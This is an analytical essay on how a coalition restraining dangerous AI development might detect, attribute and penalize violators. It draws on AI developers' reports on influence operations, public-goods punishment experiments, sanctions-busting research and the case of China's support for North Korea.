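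A cyberattack has a victim with a reason to look for the culprit, but a hidden program may harm nobody while it runs. The coalition could therefore go a long time without suspecting anything, and the absence of alarms would be little evidence of compliance. On the other hand, the coalition may find the program before anyone uses what it produces. It can then watch the site, gather more evidence and demand access instead of relying on one ambiguous signal. An innocent suspect can clear itself by letting inspectors into its data centers. Baliga and colleagues leave communication between suspects and defender to future work, so their model may make secret development look harder to deter than it is.

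Detecting a large violation also tends to help identify the violator. A training site with tens of thousands of chips must be on some state's territory, so whoever finds it knows at least which government to ask. But the owner of the land may not be the violator, especially if a foreign customer has rented the computers. Even diffuse traces can narrow the search, as they did when scientists traced unexplained emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas. In the pathogen case, however, the coalition may learn of a release before it has any idea which laboratory to look for.

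The model is probably too optimistic in two respects. It assumes that one attacker's gain doesn't depend on what the others do, but a state that suspects its rival of building a decisive technology has an added reason to build one too, even if attribution is perfect. It also assumes a single defender with a single confidence threshold. If one coalition member acts at 40 percent confidence and another insists on 90, they will disagree about whether the same evidence justifies acting, and a patron can use the disagreement as a reason to keep shielding its client.

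### How developers traced AI-assisted operations

The closest real evidence on attribution comes from companies that run AI models for customers, which investigate misuse of their own services and publish some of what they find. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators ran a sham research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities to publish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

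Both groups connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, but OpenAI concluded that the accounts appeared to originate in Russia and Iran. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and Persian, and they also used ChatGPT for their internal paperwork. In *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, Huo (2026) reports that the Russians' updates to their bosses provided information about campaigns not previously linked to Russia.

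Attribution was much weaker beyond the country of origin. OpenAI saw signs linking the Russian campaign to an organization known as Politology or La Compania, which reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but it did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor. It named no person or organization in the Iranian case. A coalition could use findings like these to press a government for answers, but they would hardly justify punishing that government for the campaign, since they don't establish who gave the orders.

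Other reports also mix firm and tentative findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces a group of accounts to Russia. The accounts promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, so the apparent source and the real one were in different countries. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators of Chinese origin who campaigned against American data centers, but calls the social media accounts connected to a second group only "likely inauthentic".

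Companies can identify violators more easily when they share information. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how a report by its competitor Anthropic enabled OpenAI to link an influence operation to an actor whose campaign OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The actor had moved from one company's model to the other's, and neither company could have made the connection alone.

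These successes are weak evidence of how many operations go unnoticed, because the reports cover only the ones developers caught. Detection may also be too slow. The earliest Iranian article OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025, about fifteen months before the report came out, and a forbidden AI project might succeed in less time than that.

### When the model runs on private hardware

Much of this evidence existed only because the operators used somebody else's computers. If an operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer can't see its prompts or ban it. Some operators may already be looking for alternatives. In 2025, OpenAI found that Chinese-language accounts using ChatGPT for phishing and malware had also asked it about further automation through DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' parameters. By one measure, the best open-weight models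 are only about three months behind the most capable models, so an operator would lose little capability by leaving the hosted services.

Investigators would still have the traces an operation leaves in the world. The Russian center employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for, but they could describe who hired and paid them. The Iranian operators corresponded with editors. Fake documents from the Russian campaign spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Such traces may reveal that an operation exists, but they are less likely than the operators' own reports to their superiors to identify the people in charge.

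Unlike an influence campaign, a forbidden project does not need an audience. A large training run on private hardware would still need chips, electricity and staff, but a small group using an open-weight model to help design a pathogen might leave investigators almost nothing to find except its purchases of laboratory supplies.

### The case that AI helps the investigators

AI might also make violators easier to catch. It can read far more customs records, satellite images and intercepted messages than human analysts can, and coalition members with the best models and the most computing power would gain the most. Violators who rely on AI may also write down things they would once have said in person, as the Russian operators did. Older methods of investigation still work too. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI was most struck by how closely the two October campaigns resembled pre-AI influence operations,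 with some of the work made easier.

AI can fabricate evidence as well as analyze it. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. A violator could use the same techniques in a false flag, to incriminate someone else. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence carried out a false flag without AI in 2018, when it attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In an extension of their model, Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to imitate aggressive actors whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against such actors is the most convincing. Now that AI can fabricate evidence, a coalition should therefore be especially careful when the evidence points to such an actor.

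The balance between forgers and investigators probably depends on the size of the violation. Large sites have physical traces that are hard to fake and that AI can help find. For small groups, the evidence is mostly digital, and forgers may be able to keep up with investigators. Even where AI improves detection, finding more violations can weaken deterrence if they are hard to attribute, as the Iranian example suggests.

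### Making host states answerable

Since trade penalties reach a non-state group only through its host state, a coalition might hold the host responsible. This would narrow the suspects from an unknown number of groups to fewer than 200 governments. In 2010, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed a strict version of this for cyberspace, in which a government would be held responsible for every attack from its territory, even those it had not approved.

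A strict rule gives governments a strong reason to police their territory. Baliga and colleagues object that the apparent origin of an attack is weak evidence of guilt, so the rule would lead to punishing the innocent. This problem would grow as deterrence succeeded, because a larger share of alarms would be false. Under such a rule, Abu Dhabi could have been punished for what three teenagers did in 1998. The rule would also reward anyone who routed an attack through a rival's territory and do little to deter a host government too weak to control the group.

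The coalition could instead judge a host by its own conduct, such as whether it outlaws the forbidden activity and investigates when asked. Governments do these things more or less openly, so much of the attribution problem disappears. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, takes this approach to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the United Nations' summary, states must not support non-state actors that seek such weapons. They must also have domestic controls against proliferation. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that the resolution calls for laws making such groups' weapons work a crime.

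States have widely complied with Security Council resolution 1540, at least formally. At least 140 had laws against proliferation by 2011, up from 65 in 2006, according to the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011). By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report on their measures and 157 had named a contact point, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

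Coverage is less complete than these totals suggest. BWC ISU (2022), the support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention, cited a UN background paper which found that states had on record 61 percent of possible measures for nuclear weapons, 58 percent for chemical weapons and only 50 percent for biological weapons. AI-assisted non-state actors cause the most concern in the biological category.

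The 1540 Committee tracks each state's measures in tables called the *1540 Matrices*, which carry a warning that a mark shows only that the state has taken some relevant step, not that it has met the obligation. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee takes great care to avoid assessing whether individual states comply. Without such assessments, there is no agreed basis for penalizing a negligent host, so a restraint coalition would have to judge compliance itself.

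Making them would expose the coalition to the same politics. Only six of the nine seats on the committee's expert group were filled in March 2026, and the group's proposals go ahead only if no committee member objects. The United States wants the committee to supervise the experts less closely, while Russia insists on strict direction. In November 2025 the United States complained that a single Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. If a coalition gave every member such a veto, any member could block a finding against its client.

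## Experiments on punishment, retaliation and doubt

The defender in the attribution model punishes only when it is confident enough of a suspect's guilt, but real people are less disciplined. Economists have studied punishment mostly with the public-goods game, in which players decide how much money to put into a shared pool. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. Contributing corresponds to exercising restraint in a coalition.

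In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) gave each of four players 20 tokens a round and paid every player 0.4 tokens for each token contributed to a shared pool. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pool of 60 pays each player 24. The contributors end with 24 and the free-rider, who kept 20, ends with 44. If the fourth player had also contributed everything, all four would have ended with 32. Free-riding therefore gains that player 12 tokens and costs each of the others 8.

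Each player then receives 10 more tokens and can spend some of them on punishment. Each token spent takes three away from its target. If each contributor spends two, the free-rider loses 18, which is more than it gained by free-riding. But each contributor would rather leave the punishing to the other two, so selfish players would never punish. In practice many people do, and contributions usually rise as a result.

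### Choosing whether to live under sanctions

In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose before every round between a community where they could punish and reward one another and one where they could not. The 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven groups of twelve. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports the original figures alongside those of a much larger replication.

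In the first round, 37 percent of the original players chose the community with sanctions, but 93 percent chose it in the last. Before round 5, members of the community with sanctions earned about 37 tokens a round, compared with 43 in the other community, partly because punishment was expensive. After round 5, they earned 47 and the others 41. In the last round they contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens, while the few players in the other community contributed 3.2.

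The replication, with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, met all of its preregistered criteria in five of the laboratories. Only 64 percent of players in Oxford chose sanctions in the last round, and players in Oxford and Warsaw did not earn significantly more by choosing them. In Valencia, sanctions took about ten rounds to become profitable.

For a coalition that wants outsiders to join, this result is better evidence for benefits that only members receive, such as access to supervised computing clusters, than for penalties on outsiders. A player who left the community with sanctions also lost access to its shared pool. With full contributions, members earned 52 tokens a round, while a player in a community where nobody contributed earned 40, so leaving cost 12 tokens a round even though nobody could punish the player who left. Outsiders to a restraint coalition don't face this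 loss, because they benefit from the members' restraint whether or not they join.

### Retaliation

In most early experiments, people who were punished could not retaliate. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a stage in which they could. The 84 participants, students at a London university, played in groups of four for ten rounds. Some stayed in the same group throughout and others changed groups every round.

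In the fixed groups, players contributed an average of 3.5 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 8.4 when they could both punish and retaliate. In a small control session where they could punish but not retaliate, they contributed 14.8. Retaliation also made cooperation less durable. By the last round, contributions had fallen to about 3 tokens when players could retaliate, compared with 12.5 in the control session.

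Players in fixed groups retaliated after 30 percent of punishments, and 41 percent of these reprisals were harsher than the original punishment. Contributors punished less often than in comparable experiments without retaliation, although they had more free-riding to punish. Punishment was also less effective. Only 30 percent of its targets contributed more afterwards, compared with 89 percent in an earlier experiment without retaliation. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), concludes that cooperation breaks down and that groups earn less than they would with no punishment at all.

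There were only six fixed groups, and they varied widely. One group of like-minded players kept its contributions fairly high. In another, three strong cooperators gave up after one player persistently held back. Players also could not penalize those who failed to punish, as a coalition might. Nor could they talk to each other, and Andrighetto et al. found that contributions and earnings are higher when players have fixed identities and can communicate, whether or not retaliation is possible. Since governments talk to one another constantly, Nikiforakis's result may overstate how easily retaliation would break up a coalition of states.

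Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, tested an arrangement closer to a coalition. 315 students in Bologna played in groups of three, representing a small, a medium and a large country. In one treatment, players could sign a treaty that committed them to contribute if another player also signed, and to punish anyone who held back. Punishing cost money, and punished players could retaliate. The treaty increased cooperation compared with a game without punishment, but it left players no better off overall.

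The penalties were weakest against the largest player, as trade sanctions tend to be. The large player gained 4 points by holding back, the medium one 6 and the small one 8. Each punisher could fine them 2, 5 and 8 points respectively. Both other players therefore had to punish the large one just to cancel its gain, while one punisher could cancel the small one's. A restraint coalition would have the same trouble with a large economy that refused to join.

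### Unreliable evidence

Grechenig and colleagues studied what happens when players are unsure who has contributed. They recruited 192 participants in Bonn, mostly students, and varied how often the game showed a player's true contribution rather than a random number. Each observer saw a separate report, so the same player could look generous to one and selfish to another.

At 50 percent accuracy, each observer had a 15 percent chance of seeing a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer from a player who had given all 20. The chance that at least one of the three observers saw such a low contribution was 39 percent.

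The table shows the results over ten rounds. The gain captured is zero if nobody contributes and 100 percent if everybody contributes fully and nobody punishes.

| Treatment | Opportunities to punish that players used | Average contribution | Gain captured, rounds 1–5 | Gain captured, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, always accurate | 12.8% | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| Punishment, 90% accurate | 17.5% | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
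| Punishment, 50% accurate | 25.2% | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| No punishment, 50% accurate | – | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |

Grechenig and colleagues found that players punished about twice as often when their information was 50 percent accurate as when it was perfect, though a little more mildly each time. The researchers had expected doubt to make people more reluctant to punish. At 50 percent accuracy, players would have earned far more if nobody had punished. Even 10 percent error removed most of the benefit that punishment brought in the later rounds, although contributions hardly fell.

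Mistaken punishment also discouraged contributions. Free-riders tended to contribute more after others punished them, but players who had given at least the average tended to contribute less. The attribution model predicts that doubt weakens deterrence because a careful defender holds back from retaliating. In the laboratory, however, doubt did harm because players punished too readily and punished the wrong people.

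Grechenig and colleagues conclude that when information is poor, it may be best to rule out sanctions through a high standard of proof. That advice fits disputes in which the parties can tolerate an unpunished violation, but it's harder to accept when one violation could be catastrophic. A coalition facing that risk has more reason to gather better evidence.

Ten rounds may be too few for punishment to produce a net gain, so Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, ran a game of 50 rounds with 339 students in Sydney. In groups of three, each player contributed either 20 tokens or nothing. In half the treatments, the public record showed one contribution in ten as no contribution. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target in one version of the game and six in another.

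| Punishment available | Contribution, accurate record | Earnings, accurate record | Contribution, 10% error | Earnings, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Moderate | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Severe | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

Harsher punishment increased both contributions and earnings when the record was accurate. When the record contained errors, moderate punishment produced the lowest earnings of the three options. Severe punishment kept contributions high but left players only about as well off as no punishment did. The drop in earnings from 22.0 to 19.1 under moderate punishment is statistically significant in the regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages, so the evidence that moderate punishment does harm is weaker than the evidence that it fails to help.

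Even when all three members of a group contribute, the record will wrongly show at least one of them as a free-rider in 27 percent of rounds. In a group of ten, the figure would be 65 percent. At the average contribution rates in the experiment, about 8 percent of the apparent free-riders were innocent under moderate punishment and 29 percent under severe punishment. As in the attribution model, the share of suspects who are innocent rises as deterrence becomes more effective.

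In this game, a contributor could look like a free-rider, but never the reverse. With secret AI development, the more worrying error is a violation that looks like compliance. Grechenig's design includes both kinds of error.

It is also unclear how much the severity of punishment matters. Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* studied a different game, in which one player can take from another and a third party decides whether to punish. It found that potential violators respond strongly to the expected probability of punishment but not to its severity. This suggests that better detection and attribution would deter violations more than threats of heavier punishment would.

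Groups seem to do better when they decide on punishment together. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), groups that decided by majority vote whether to punish a member cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished individually, whether or not the record contained errors. A central punisher is less clearly useful. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (2016) finds that a central authority stops the punishment of cooperators but does not increase cooperation. These results favor a coalition judging the evidence jointly before any member acts, provided that no single member can veto the decision.

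### Trade as leverage

A coalition could also make free trade conditional on restraint. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, studied whether people would choose to create such a link and whether it would work. In their main setting, outsiders can respond to tariffs with their own. As in Hagen and Schneider's model, a country then benefits from joining only if enough others join, so its choice depends on what it expects them to do.

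The experiment compared two ways of creating the link. Under the unilateral rule, one player's vote made everyone play the linked game. Under the multilateral rule, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to make joining worthwhile for the rest. In an earlier version of the study, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) report that players attempted the link more often under the unilateral rule but coordinated less reliably once they had it. The multilateral rule produced better results overall, especially when the gains from trade were small relative to those from the public good.

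This supports the minimum participation clause in Barrett's earlier model. But the players had time to wait, whereas a restraint coalition may lose its chokepoints while it waits.

### Whether firms refuse sanctioned customers

Governments usually rely on private firms to carry out financial sanctions. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) tested whether firms do so. They sent more than 10,000 emails to law firms, accountants and incorporation services around the world, asking for a shell company or a corporate bank account. Some emails used the names of six Russian officials under sanctions, with only the middle initial changed. Others used ordinary names from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

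The sanctions came from Magnitsky laws, which forbid firms to do business with named people. The United States passed the first such law in 2012. The first round ran from November 2019 to December 2020. The second was in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The table shows the share of emails that firms did not answer, since ignoring emails was their main way of turning customers away.

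| Firms' location | Round | Ordinary name | Sanctioned name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with Magnitsky laws | Before invasion | 75.6% | 77.5% |
| Countries with Magnitsky laws | After invasion | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Other countries | Before invasion | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| Other countries | After invasion | 63.0% | 77.4% |

Before the invasion, firms barely distinguished between the two kinds of customer, even where the law required it. Afterwards they avoided the sanctioned names, although the law had not changed. Findley and colleagues stress that the reaction was stronger in countries with Magnitsky laws, but by this measure the gap between the two kinds of customer was 16 percentage points there and 14 elsewhere. Public attention to the war therefore seems to have mattered much more than the law.

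Some firms remained willing to help. In countries with Magnitsky laws, 4.2 percent of emails from sanctioned names before the invasion drew a reply that did not ask for proper proof of identity, and 3.3 percent did so afterwards. If firms respond independently, a sanctioned person would need to send about 53 emails before the invasion, and 69 after it, for a 90 percent chance of at least one such reply. Sending the extra 16 emails would take little effort. The experiment stopped at correspondence, however, so some of these firms might have asked for identification later.

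Chip distributors and cloud companies would have a similar role in enforcing limits on AI. They might be easier to supervise because there are fewer of them, but a coalition that has to last for decades can't count on the attention that a new war brings.

### From students to states

Simulations with human players come closer to the decisions that governments would face. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI, have described patterns from 43 games over four years. International agreements emerged repeatedly, and so did challenges to them. The games can reveal problems that planners have overlooked, but they can't measure how much a penalty deters, because they have no control group and the facilitators help shape events.

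Laboratory experiments can measure these effects only for small stakes. Grechenig's participants earned an average of about 14 euros, and there is no reason to expect a 10 percent error rate to reduce states' gains by the same share. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to states, because a government that expects retaliation has less reason to punish, and one that is penalized despite complying has less reason to keep complying.

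Even the claim that costly punishment supports cooperation may not hold far outside the laboratory. Guala (2010) accepts that such punishment works in experiments but finds little evidence that it does in studies of small societies and of communities that manage shared resources. The institutions that people develop for themselves tend to rely on long relationships and on sanctions that are easy to impose. This is a problem for a coalition whose main penalties place a heavy burden on the members that impose them, though it also suggests reducing that burden.

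The largest gap is that, in most of these games, a free-rider cannot escape punishment by leaving the group, finding another supplier or asking a friend to cover its fine. In terms of the inequality, s is zero and the power to inflict the loss L never declines. Researchers could test escape more directly by letting players pay to shield themselves or one another from punishment, and by lowering the price of that protection as the game goes on.

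## Sanctions records: what patrons do to penalties

Sanctioned states, unlike players in laboratory experiments, can often get help from another state. In 2012 the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payments. Iran then sold natural gas to Turkey for lira and used the lira to buy gold, which the sanctions did not cover. After the press noticed, couriers began carrying the gold to Dubai in hand luggage. Turkey's gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. In *Busted Sanctions*, Early finds the case puzzling because Turkey and the Emirates were both military allies of the United States.

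A patron's help raises s, the share of the penalty that the patron compensates. The sanctions records mostly measure how often sanctions succeed when the target has help and how much of its lost trade is rerouted, but they rarely measure s directly.

### What one sanctions buster does

Early studied 96 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions for political ends between 1950 and 2002. The study defines a sanctions buster as a third state that responds to sanctions by expanding its economic dealings with the target in ways that reduce the harm. Most earlier studies recorded only whether a target received significant help at any point, and they found no clear effect on whether sanctions succeeded. The first two chapters of Early's book, starting with *Why Busted Sanctions Lead to Broken Sanctions Policies*, argue that help has to be measured year by year because it comes and goes.

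A trade-based buster must be one of the target's major trading partners, and its trade with the target must grow markedly after the sanctions begin. For aid, Early looked at yearly changes in the total official development assistance the target received from all donors. The table gives the main estimates, which Early summarized in Cato Unbound's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*. A modest change in aid means about $230 million.

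| Outside support in a given year | Chance that sanctions succeed | Chance that they end in failure |
|---|---|---|
| One trade-based buster | 30% lower | 7% higher |
| Modest rise in foreign aid | 9% lower | 41% higher |
| Modest fall in foreign aid | 9% higher | 30% lower |

Early does not say whether these are relative changes or percentage points, but the 30 percent is almost certainly relative. About two thirds of the 96 cases failed, after almost nine years on average. That makes more than 550 years of failed sanctions against about 33 successes, so the chance of success in an average year was at most about 6 percent and could not fall by 30 points. The aid figures are probably relative too, since sanctions ended in failure in only about one year in ten. The 7 percent could be either. A relative change would raise the yearly chance of giving up from 10 percent to 10.7 percent, which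 hardly matters, while a change in points would raise it to 17 percent.

A relative drop of 30 percent makes a small difference in any one year, but the gap grows over time. If sanctions have a 5 percent chance of working each year, their chance of working within ten years is 40 percent. With a sanctions buster present throughout, the yearly chance is 3.5 percent and the ten-year chance is 30 percent.

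The busters may not account for the whole effect. Traders may expand their business with a target because they expect it to hold out, so some of the causation may run the other way. The university course notes *Chapter 6 Sanctions Enforcement (Week 6)* also question the measure's use of a three-year average and its cutoff for a major trading partner, which is 5 percent of the target's trade. Britain, Italy, Japan and West Germany all qualified as busters for South Africa in the 1980s, although each had limited sanctions of its own, and South Africa still ended apartheid. A target with busters can therefore give way, though perhaps later than it otherwise would have.

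### Why allies may be the busters

Early also found that close American allies were far more likely than other countries to become trade-based sanctions busters. Cuba, for example, traded with Britain, Canada, Japan, Spain and France during and after the Cold War. Early argues that the United States hesitates to punish an ally whose cooperation it needs elsewhere, so firms can do business from allied territory in relative safety. After the Emirates allied with the United States in 1994, their trade with Iran grew faster.

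Golub (2020), in *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting*, objects to how such findings are reached. Canada had a defense pact with the United States for at least ten years before the sanctions on Cuba began. If Canada also traded heavily with Cuba in those years, its later trade is weak evidence of sanctions busting. The right comparison is between an alliance's effect on trade with sanctions in place and its effect without them. Reanalyzing data from 1950 to 2006 using this comparison, Golub found that some of the central findings of earlier research changed. The claim about allies is therefore less secure than it appears in the book.

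If it does hold, the outsiders' best trading partners could be the restraint coalition's own friends, or even its members. The coalition couldn't assume a state that shares its fear of the technology would also stop its own firms from selling to a violator.

### Newer estimates

*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on sanctions using the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. It reports that sanctions usually do large and lasting damage to the target's economy but often fail to change its policy. One reason it suggests is that third countries replace part of the lost trade. Each country's effect is usually small, but the combined effect can be large. China and India's combined share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from 26 percent in 2021 to about 75 percent in early 2023.

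On average, however, other countries trade less with a sanctioned state. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2022), in *Do China and Russia Undermine US Sanctions?*, compared the trade of 184 countries from 1995 to 2019, before, during and after American sanctions. Russia's trade with the targets did not change. China's fell even more than America's, partly, it seems, because the targets' currencies and industries weakened and the targets could afford fewer imports. The general pattern also held for a group of sensitive goods that included arms and nuclear-related items.

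This contradicts Early less than it might seem to, because in Early's account rivals of the United States help sanctioned countries mainly through aid, which trade statistics miss. The countries that bust sanctions through trade are few and well placed, so an average over all targets can hide them. But the finding does count against the assumption that a rival power will automatically replace whatever the coalition withholds, since China and Russia mostly did not do so between 1995 and 2019.

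Russia's own case after 2022 is the closest thing to a measurement of s. Felbermayr and colleagues cite estimates by Yalcin et al. that Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey became much cheaper, perhaps enough to outweigh all the trade Russia lost with the West. On that estimate, s could exceed 1 for trade as a whole.

Replacement was much less complete for the goods that Western governments banned. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) report that Russia's imports of banned products from the sanctioning countries fell by 55 percent after the war began. Its total imports of those products fell by 27 percent through 2023, despite substantial rerouting through third countries. If the two figures are comparable, other routes and suppliers made up at most about half of the loss, and less if Russia also bought these products from other countries before the war.

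Denying particular goods thus seems to hold up better against patrons than general economic punishment does. An oil exporter can find new customers, but a buyer of specialized machinery needs someone who makes it or is willing to smuggle it. Chips also leak through third countries, but the leaks need not replace the whole supply. In the worked example at the start, though, restraint failed once s passed 0.25, so replacing even half of the loss would have been too much.

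### Patrons who want profit and patrons who want something else

Trade with a sanctioned state can be very profitable because the state pays more for its imports and gets less for its exports, and firms from the sanctioning country no longer compete. Private traders do most of this business, while their government protects or tolerates it. They can also carry more dangerous goods along the same routes. For example, the A. Q. Khan network, which sold nuclear technology, used Dubai as a hub.

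Aid costs the patron money, so Early expects it only when a government has a strong political motive, has resources to spare and cannot achieve the same thing through ordinary trade. The Soviet Union and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez both met these conditions when they supported Cuba. China after the Cold War was a partial exception because it gave Cuba aid on top of profitable trade.

A coalition can usually deter a profit-seeking patron if it can threaten something worth more to the patron than the trade. After the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it threatened secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties for dealing with the target. The European Union still supported the agreement, and European governments wanted their firms to stay in Iran. The EU gave the firms a right to compensation for losses from such sanctions and set up a special payment channel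 called Instex. The firms left anyway because, according to KSE (2025), they could not risk losing access to the dollar and the American financial system.

Inducements may also work. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, trade between the sanctioning state and third countries tends to become cheaper after sanctions begin, possibly because the sanctioning state rewards countries that keep their distance from the target.

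Traders are easy to replace. Early argues that when the United States closes one route, the target may have several other countries ready to take over, while the burden of closing each one is out of proportion to the benefit. He therefore considers trade-based busting harder to counter overall than aid, even though each trader is easier to deter. A sanctioned state can fairly reliably find someone who profits from trading with it, but few governments will subsidize one for decades. A client suffers badly if its patron stops, and Cuba needed several patrons in succession.

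A political patron is hard to buy off or deter. Fining its banks does not change its reason for supporting its client, and a powerful patron can retaliate. The coalition would have to address that reason, perhaps by assuring the patron that its client will survive without the forbidden technology, or by persuading it that the client's program endangers the patron too. The second argument may be stronger for advanced AI than it was for Cuba, because the Soviet Union had nothing to fear from Cuba's trade.

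### Whether punishing the busters works

Few governments put much effort into enforcing sanctions, so there is little evidence on what enforcement achieves. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson 2022) examined penalties that the US Treasury's sanctions office imposed between 2003 and 2015, and found that American trade with sanctioned states fell after the office penalized violators. The office can punish foreign firms as well as American ones. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for handling transactions for sanctioned countries.

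Early and Peterson's result is encouraging about firms. Findley and colleagues had found that a law alone barely affected how firms treated sanctioned customers, and visible penalties may be what the law needed to change their behavior. But Early and Peterson measured the trade of American firms, over which the US government has direct power. Their result does not show that penalties stop a foreign government from protecting its traders or make the target more likely to give way.

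Other evidence suggests that pressure on third countries does reach the target's economy. Felbermayr and colleagues report that American sanctions harmed Cuba significantly more by discouraging its trade with other countries than they did directly. Cuba still did not give in. The pressure also depends on the target's partners needing the United States more than they need the target. A restraint coalition might have similar leverage over third countries as long as it controlled the best AI services or chips.

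### The sanctions that never happened

All these estimates cover only sanctions that were imposed, which are an unrepresentative sample. If a threat is credible, a government that would give in to sanctions has good reason to give in beforehand, so the sanctions that are imposed fall mostly on governments that will hold out. Imposed sanctions change the target's policy in around a quarter of cases, but according to Felbermayr and colleagues, the figure rises to over half when researchers include threats. Even the higher figure leaves out governments that never tested a bomb or invaded a neighbor because they foresaw the response. A restraint coalition would work mainly by deterring governments in this way, so the failure rate of imposed sanctions probably makes its prospects look worse than they are.

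A second gap misleads in the opposite direction. *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions* (Wei 2023) models a state that decides whether to impose sanctions, knowing that a third state is looking to exploit them. The third state then decides whether to bust the sanctions, and the first decides whether to enforce them. Both know what the other wants.

As an invented example, suppose success is worth 100 to the sanctioning state, it loses 20 by imposing sanctions, and they have a 40 percent chance of working. It expects a net gain of 20 and imposes them. If a patron would cut the chance to 25 percent, the expected gain falls to 5, and the state still goes ahead. But suppose the patron would also gain influence over the target, a further loss of 10 for the sanctioning state. It now expects to lose 5, so it imposes no sanctions unless it would lose more than that at home by doing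 nothing. The databases then contain no case, so the patron's effect does not appear in them.

Something like this happened in 2018, after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The Trump administration refused to halt arms sales to Saudi Arabia, citing among its concerns that Russia or China would sell the arms instead. In the model, sanctions are less likely when the patron's motive is geopolitical. The most powerful patrons may therefore appear least in the data, because their clients are not sanctioned. Early's 30 percent figure comes from cases in which the United States thought sanctions worth trying, and a determined great-power patron might do more harm than that.

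A government can also impose sanctions to satisfy its public and then not enforce them. Wei's example is President George H. W. Bush, who sanctioned China after the Tiananmen killings in 1989 but sent a secret envoy to say that he did not intend to be strict. Such cases look like failures of sanctions, although the sanctions were never fully enforced. Wei's model implies that a patron is less likely to interfere when the issue matters greatly to the sanctioning state, because the patron then expects enforcement. A coalition that convincingly treated a violation as a threat to its survival would therefore be better able to discourage patrons from interfering than most past sanctioning states were.

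The spread of alternatives may also be making threats less effective. Before the 1970s, a large country was no more likely to have sanctions in place against a much smaller one than against an equal. Since the 1990s it has been more likely, and increasingly so. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that small countries once gave in to threats, but that globalization has given them more ways to evade sanctions, so large countries now have to carry out their threats. If so, the growing number of sanctions is partly a sign that threats have become less effective. The spread of AI suppliers could similarly force a restraint coalition to impose penalties that it once only had to threaten.

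### North Korea and the patron with a veto

North Korea built its nuclear arsenal despite sanctions as broad as any state has faced. The UN Security Council first imposed them in 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, and China and Russia voted in favor. By 2023, essentially every other country in the Global Sanctions Database had sanctions against North Korea.

Early attributes much of North Korea's endurance under sanctions to China. From 1996 to 2005, China sent North Korea an average of 195,000 tons of food a year, and in some years it supplied more than 70 percent of the country's imported oil. One estimate puts China's total aid between 1990 and 2005 at $100 million to $200 million a year, a small sum for a great power, though secret aid may have added much more. China wants to avoid a collapse on its border, a flood of refugees and a unified, pro-Western Korea, and no trade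 penalty would remove those concerns.

China accounted for 31 to 40 percent of North Korea's trade from 2005 to 2008. As other countries withdrew, its share rose to 84 percent in 2012. China's decision therefore mattered more than everyone else's, and the coalition did not come close to full pressure even with nearly every state participating.

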